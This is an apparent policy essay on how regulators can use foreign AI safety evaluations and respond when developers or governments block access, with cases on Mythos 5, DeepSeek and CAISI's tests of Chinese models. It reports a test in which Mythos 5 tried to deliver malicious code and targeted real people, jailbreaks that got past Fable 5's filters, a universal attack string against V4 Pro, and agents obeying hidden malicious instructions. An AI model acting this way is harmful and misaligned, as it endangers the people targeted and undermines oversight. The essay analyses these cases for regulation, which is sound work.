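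The Mythos 5 system card described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", but in scenarios run by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time, against 8% for Opus 4.8. The gap might be smaller with longer runs, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space to continue, and when it held back, it usually cited practical obstacles in its reasoning.

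The accounts aren't fully independent, though. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, and AISI ran its simulations with Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Any flaw in how Opus 5 imitates the real internet would affect all of AISI's scenarios.

### Conditions for relying on a foreign result

A regulator needs the full report, because press accounts lose important details. For example, Kumari calls the October analyses "a joint review", which could lead a regulator to count two sources as one. The British institute does well at publishing full reports. CAISI does worse, although it published joint reports with the British institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Many of CAISI's evaluations have no public report, presumably including those of models that were never released.

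The foreign institute should also have tested the version that the regulator's own public uses. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the filters that block hacking, and Anthropic restricts that model to approved organisations. Most Europeans would use the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has the filters. The July test therefore provides evidence about how far the model restrains itself, but very little about whether Fable 5 would help a European criminal.

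Comparable risk standards are harder to find. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* describes the EU as wanting several independent checks tied to specific threats, while the United States relies mainly on companies' internal standards or the industry's. CAISI concentrates on national security. The EU's Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation, so a model might pass CAISI's evaluation without being tested for one of the Code's four risks. Even where the topics match, US officials may accept a risk that EU officials wouldn't. A regulator can still use the foreign institute's measurements and judge for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

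The British reports are strongest in disclosing the limits on the evaluators' access. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lacked training records, relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning, and left Astra out of some experiments because it was too suspicious of the simulation. A regulator can tell from this which conclusions to discount. CAISI's agreements don't guarantee foreign officials access to similar disclosures.

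The United States most clearly fails the condition that the home government should have no conflict of interest. The US government buys from American AI developers and wants them to stay ahead of China. It has also fought with one of them, Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the White House pushed out CAISI's newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. A foreign regulator would therefore have reason to ask for the evidence behind a harsh finding about Anthropic or a favourable one about a rival. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models raise the same problem.

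Britain has less at stake in the American companies, although Google DeepMind is based in London. But the British institute depends on the companies' goodwill and loses staff to them. Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp has worked with the British and EU governments, told Axios that people on the British side had several times given two weeks' notice or less and then joined OpenAI.

A foreign evaluator can also lose access to a model. Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back from AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later in September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI did eventually test Mythos 5.1, but a regulator that had planned to rely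 on a British result at release would not have had one.

### Shared formats for reports and incidents

If institutes described their tests in the same way, regulators could at least compare them. Christoph's proposed standard summary would do much of this. He also cites a RAND proposal for an EU task force that would judge evaluations by four criteria:

- internal validity, or whether the test measures what it claims to
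- external validity, or whether the result holds outside the test
- reproducibility
- portability, or whether someone in another country can use the result

A common format would do the most to help one government use another's evaluation. In the July case, it would have shown the number of runs for each model and the state of the filters, which officials in Canberra had to work out from two documents.

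The form wouldn't have shown whether AISI's 0.3% or Anthropic's 30% is the better guide to Mythos 5.1, because a form can only record what the testers believe about external validity. Christoph also expects some countries with AI ambitions of their own to prefer domestic systems, even at a higher cost, because they want to build up their own evaluators.

Incident reports are further from a common format. The Commission has published a template for general-purpose models and wants it to match the OECD's reporting framework, but the criteria for a "serious" incident are still partly unspecified. The July test might not qualify, since AISI found no harm. OpenAI has introduced its own disclosure format, which IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes as covering what happened, the harm done and how the company discovered it. OpenAI warns that its examples don't show how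 often such behaviour occurs, so a shared form should also include the number of runs searched.

Each event also needs a single reference number. AISI assigned INC-2026-07-28-01 to the July incident. If Anthropic and GitHub used that number in their own reports, an international database would record the three organizations' reports as one event instead of three.

### What an institute can't pass on

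The most useful evidence from July is the full transcripts, which AISI can't simply send to Brussels because they contain details of the real people Mythos 5 targeted. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read them unredacted, while a larger group saw edited versions. AISI is also sharing them with METR for an independent review, which may be the closest a third country gets to a neutral reading. Some of the other evidence is gone because AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left on the site.

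In an ordinary evaluation, an institute learns confidential details, such as how a filter works or what an unreleased model can do. The company shares them because the institute has no power to punish it. The European Commission's AI Office does have that power, so if AISI passed on its notes and the Commission used them to fine the developer, the company would have a strong reason to refuse the institute access next time. Both governments would then know less. Classified findings are even harder to share, since the institute may be unable to explain why it thinks a model's answer is dangerous without revealing what its country's intelligence services know.

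The AI Office can avoid putting the institute in this position by going to the developer. Under Article 91, it could ask Anthropic for any findings that AISI had sent the company, and the institute would not have broken its promise. If the Office did this often, though, developers might ask to receive their results by telephone so that there would be no written record to request.

With the developer's permission, the AI Office could also ask the institute whether anything in its evaluation contradicts a specific paragraph of the model report. The answer would come without evidence, so the AI Office would be trusting the institute instead of the developer. But the institute has less to gain from a reassuring answer, and if it reported a contradiction, the AI Office would have a good reason to test the model itself.

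## When the developer or its government blocks access

Most ways of checking a safety claim require the developer's cooperation and its government's permission. In 2026 the EU had to wait for both before it could test Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed governments.

### Five months to reach Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and shared it with Project Glasswing, a group of more than forty organisations that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Members could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The UK AI Security Institute also tested it, but no EU body could. The Commission could only request access because it had no enforceable right to a model before 2 August.

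The Next Web reports that 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in May calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic turned down a hearing in the Parliament, citing short notice. Days later, OpenAI offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company was also contacting member states. The offer made OpenAI look more helpful than Anthropic, but tests of GPT-5.5 Cyber couldn't show what Mythos would do.

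Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing after Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May. The EU first needed a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the two sides were negotiating how far Anthropic could see into EU systems while officials used Mythos. A regulator that will soon supervise the company has good reason to care about what Anthropic can see.

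On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a filtered version for general use. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter didn't explain the concern behind the order in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

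The US Commerce Department told a company in a private letter that it needed an export licence. Such letters are fairly common for chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department newly treated remote use of a model through an API as an export, although three of its published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had said that remote use of software generally isn't one. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

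This reading of the law matters more to a foreign regulator than the 18 days the order lasted. If using a model counts as an export, the AI Office needs an American licence to test any model the US government chooses to control. The EU AI Act binds the developer but can't oblige the US government to grant that licence. Sending officials to San Francisco wouldn't have helped, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

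The order also showed how hard it is for other countries to judge a safety dispute between a company and its government. It was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. That is a strong defence if true, but it comes from the seller, and the government never published its own case. European officials therefore learned that Washington thought a product on sale in Europe was unsafe, but they did not see its reasons.

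The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 had returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government. On the same day the Commission confirmed that the June offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

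That summer was probably the worst period for European oversight. In June, Europeans had neither Fable 5 nor the evidence. From July they could buy it, but no EU body could test the version without its filters.

On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of argument over the type and scope of access, which the American order had made worse. The order itself accounts for 18 of the 101 days between Anthropic's offer and the announcement. European security arrangements can't explain all of the other 83 days, since ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), and got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

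The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers helped. It credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests it never had to issue a formal demand. It is also unclear which filters were on, and whether ENISA can pass its results to the AI Office for use in enforcement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence, which might rule out testing how well Mythos attacks a power company.

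The Commission has since tried to depend less on goodwill. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, promises a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, a blueprint for access to advanced models, and an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. These measures will remove the delays that Europe causes itself, but they won't help if the US government sends another letter.

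### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Anthropic negotiated throughout. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a popular chatbot and downloadable models, at first denied that European law applied to it.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected. They replied on 30 January that they didn't operate in Italy. The Garante found the reply entirely insufficient and restricted their processing of Italian users' data the same day (Garante, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The restriction took effect as soon as the companies received it, although the inquiry into what they were doing had only just opened.

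The Garante needed no evidence from DeepSeek to establish that the law applied, because anyone could see that Italians were using the service. But Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that the website still worked after the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. An order can have little effect on users when the regulator cannot enforce it against the company behind the service.

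South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further. It found that the app was sending data, including what users typed, to Volcano Engine, a company in Beijing. DeepSeek hadn't volunteered this. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, investigators detected the app silently calling servers that belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They could detect these calls with a phone and software that records network traffic.

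DeepSeek then admitted that it had overlooked some local rules. New downloads stopped in February 2025, though accounts differ on whether the company withdrew the app or the regulator halted downloads. In March DeepSeek let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. It told the regulator that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, two weeks before the findings came out.

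The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent and appoint a representative in South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that if the company accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an official order, and it would then have two months to report back. This is a good result, but the deletion had to happen in China. Although South Korean officials could watch the app stop sending data, they had to rely on DeepSeek's word that it had deleted the prompts.

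Both cases concerned personal data, not whether the models were dangerous. The orders applied to DeepSeek's own service, so an Italian firm that had downloaded the weights could keep running them on its own computers, which sent no data to DeepSeek. Downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and the company released a stronger model, V4 Pro, the following spring.

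### Testing weights without the developer

A regulator gets far more access from public weights than from a reluctant developer. It can run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't log the questions, and it has white-box access from the start. CAISI has run a series of evaluations this way.

| Model and developer | Date of test | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
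| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | Eight benchmarks, and a censorship test in four languages | Only modestly better than V3.1 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and hijacking | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
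| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | July 2026 | ExploitBench and a simulated company network | 32% on ExploitBench; completed the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in the first evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The language of a test can also affect its results. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English.

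The V4 Pro evaluation is the most useful for judging a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test their scores were close, at 97% and 100%.

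CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The fitted abilities are then put on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. These overall scores don't show that the gap was wide in programming and tiny in mathematics.

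When CAISI published the first evaluation, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the evaluation may have had a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the United States and China widening, but the article points to an independent index on which it has stayed about the same. Because the weights are public, a sceptical regulator in Brussels can rerun the public benchmarks, but not PortBench, which CAISI has good reason to keep private.

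Even careful testers get slightly different scores for the same model. CAISI's own report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, published the same month, scores it at 24%. The difference is too small to change a decision unless the threshold falls between the two scores, so 22% would be a bad threshold.

A regulator should treat any claim about safeguards on public weights as covering only users who don't try to get around them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, and public hijacking attacks never worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that whoever runs the model can remove its refusals. The research group FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro's safeguards and found that one fixed string of text worked on many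 different requests. Its *Security Stress Test* adds that a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer may also publish a model's weights after releasing the product. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, and the hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a few hacking tests. K3 gained full control of a target in none of its 41 tries, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models.

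### What weights leave out

The weights don't contain a readable record of the training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, or training on its outputs. Testing K3 might show a suspicious resemblance to that model, but only Moonshot's records could establish whether the accusation is true.

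Weights also don't record incidents inside the company. If one of Z.ai's models had broken out of a test environment, the evidence would be in Z.ai's logs.

The third gap is the hosted service, which is what most people use. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, not through Z.ai's service, and warns that results on the service could differ, especially for safeguards. Z.ai might add filters that make the service safer than the model alone, or instructions that make it less safe. Testing through ordinary accounts would reveal some of these differences, but not how long Z.ai keeps conversations.

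The US House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models (November 2026) warned that the models' behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, replies that this is presumably true of every AI system. He is right, and an American developer that withholds its training records leaves the same doubt. But a regulator can use the law to get some of those records from Anthropic, and has much less chance of getting them from Z.ai.

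### Fallback measures

How much a refusal should worry a regulator depends on who is refusing. Take the earlier assumption that 5% of new models have a serious hazard, and suppose that 60% of developers with a hazardous model would withhold the evidence, against 20% of the others. A refusal then raises the chance of a hazard to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 13.6%

If the developer's government blocks everyone, regulators lose access to safe and hazardous models at the same rate, so the chance that a blocked model is hazardous stays at 5%. The Garante could fairly count DeepSeek's reply against the company. The EU couldn't count Anthropic's silence in late June against Mythos in the same way, although the American order was itself a warning sign.

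**Presuming the worst** means deciding as if the missing evidence were bad. A regulator should do this claim by claim. If a developer won't share its tests of a model's hacking ability, officials can assume the model is as good at hacking as the strongest comparable one. If it won't show how its filters perform, they can assume the filters don't work. This disadvantages careful developers who have other reasons for secrecy, but they can fix that by sending the evidence. A developer can't do so if its government forbids it, so regulators should use the presumption to decide on protective measures, not fines.

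**Interim bans** are the fastest protection but also the least targeted. The Commission's implementing regulation provides for them in urgent cases. Anthropic said the June order amounted to recalling, over a narrow flaw, a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A ban can also use up the regulator's leverage, since a company that has already lost the market gains little by answering questions. It works best when the regulator says what the company must change to have the ban lifted, as South Korea did with DeepSeek.

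**Restricting part of a product** is less disruptive than taking all of it off sale. When Fable 5's filters block a request about hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model. A regulator could require a similar restriction for any risk where evidence is missing and leave the rest of the product on sale. Filters also block some requests wrongly, which Anthropic admits became more common in routine programming after the June changes. These restrictions don't work on weights that people have downloaded.

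**Procurement rules** don't require a finding that a model is dangerous, because a government can decline to buy it for lack of evidence. The House committee cites Huawei as a reason to act early. Congress's intelligence committee warned about the Chinese company's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Taxpayers later paid billions to remove it. Software is easier to replace than telephone masts, so the comparison probably overstates the cost of waiting. Buyers may also not know which model a product is built on, so a procurement rule should make suppliers name it. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

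**Conditions on local deployers** work best for models with public weights, because the regulator has authority over the firms that run them even if it has none over the developer. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told the committee that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic hashes. A regulator could require the same of any company that connects such a model to customers' data or payments. This would put the burden on firms that didn't build the model and can't inspect its training, and small ones may not have the staff. They could use a standard test instead. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes that American officials and developers write one covering jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors, though NIST couldn't make it binding.

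### The threat of trade retaliation

A regulator that restricts an American product may also have to deal with the American government. The Next Web reports that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and that the European Commission has agreed to scale back parts of the AI Act to improve competitiveness. Tariffs on cars or wine could harm Europe far more than one missing test report would, and the people who would pay them have nothing to do with AI.

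The threat should affect which measure a regulator chooses more than whether it asks for evidence. A request for a grading file is hard to portray as an attack on American trade, especially when European and Chinese developers get the same letter. A recall of ChatGPT would be easier to portray that way, and the Commission would want its own test results first. American officials have also weakened their own case. Their government cut off Fable 5 over a flaw it never described in public, the FTC has demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a congressional committee wants less reliance on Chinese models partly because of risks that tests might miss.

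Washington can also retaliate by withholding the models. Noqta (2026) reports that the letter ending the June controls warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A regulator that depends on one American model for its own cyber defence is in a weak position to restrict it. That is a good reason for ENISA to have access to models from several developers.

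### Whether a ban hurts users more

The best argument against restricting a model for lack of evidence is that a ban would do certain harm to prevent harm that is only a guess. Uren makes a version of this argument about Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to models with public weights, most of them Chinese. The House committee found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies also like being able to retrain a model on their own data, which closed models allow only within limits.

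The factor of 30 exaggerates what most users would lose, because it compares cheap models with the most expensive ones. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Switching to GPT-5.4 mini would have roughly doubled the bill at worst, and on some tasks it would have saved money. CAISI has an interest in that finding too, but others can repeat the calculation from published prices.

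The same argument is stronger for security. The Commission's July plan urges organisations to start using available AI, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws in their software. A ban on the best public weights would stop law-abiding defenders from using them, but not criminals. A ban on weights that are already public is therefore hard to justify on missing evidence alone, and regulators would do more good by setting conditions on the firms that deploy them.

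The argument is weaker for a closed model with strong hacking skills. If the developer switches it off for a month, users can go back to the previous version. Anthropic's customers did so in June, and most of them lost some convenience. If a regulator leaves such a model on sale without evidence about its filters and the filters fail, the people harmed may never have used the product.
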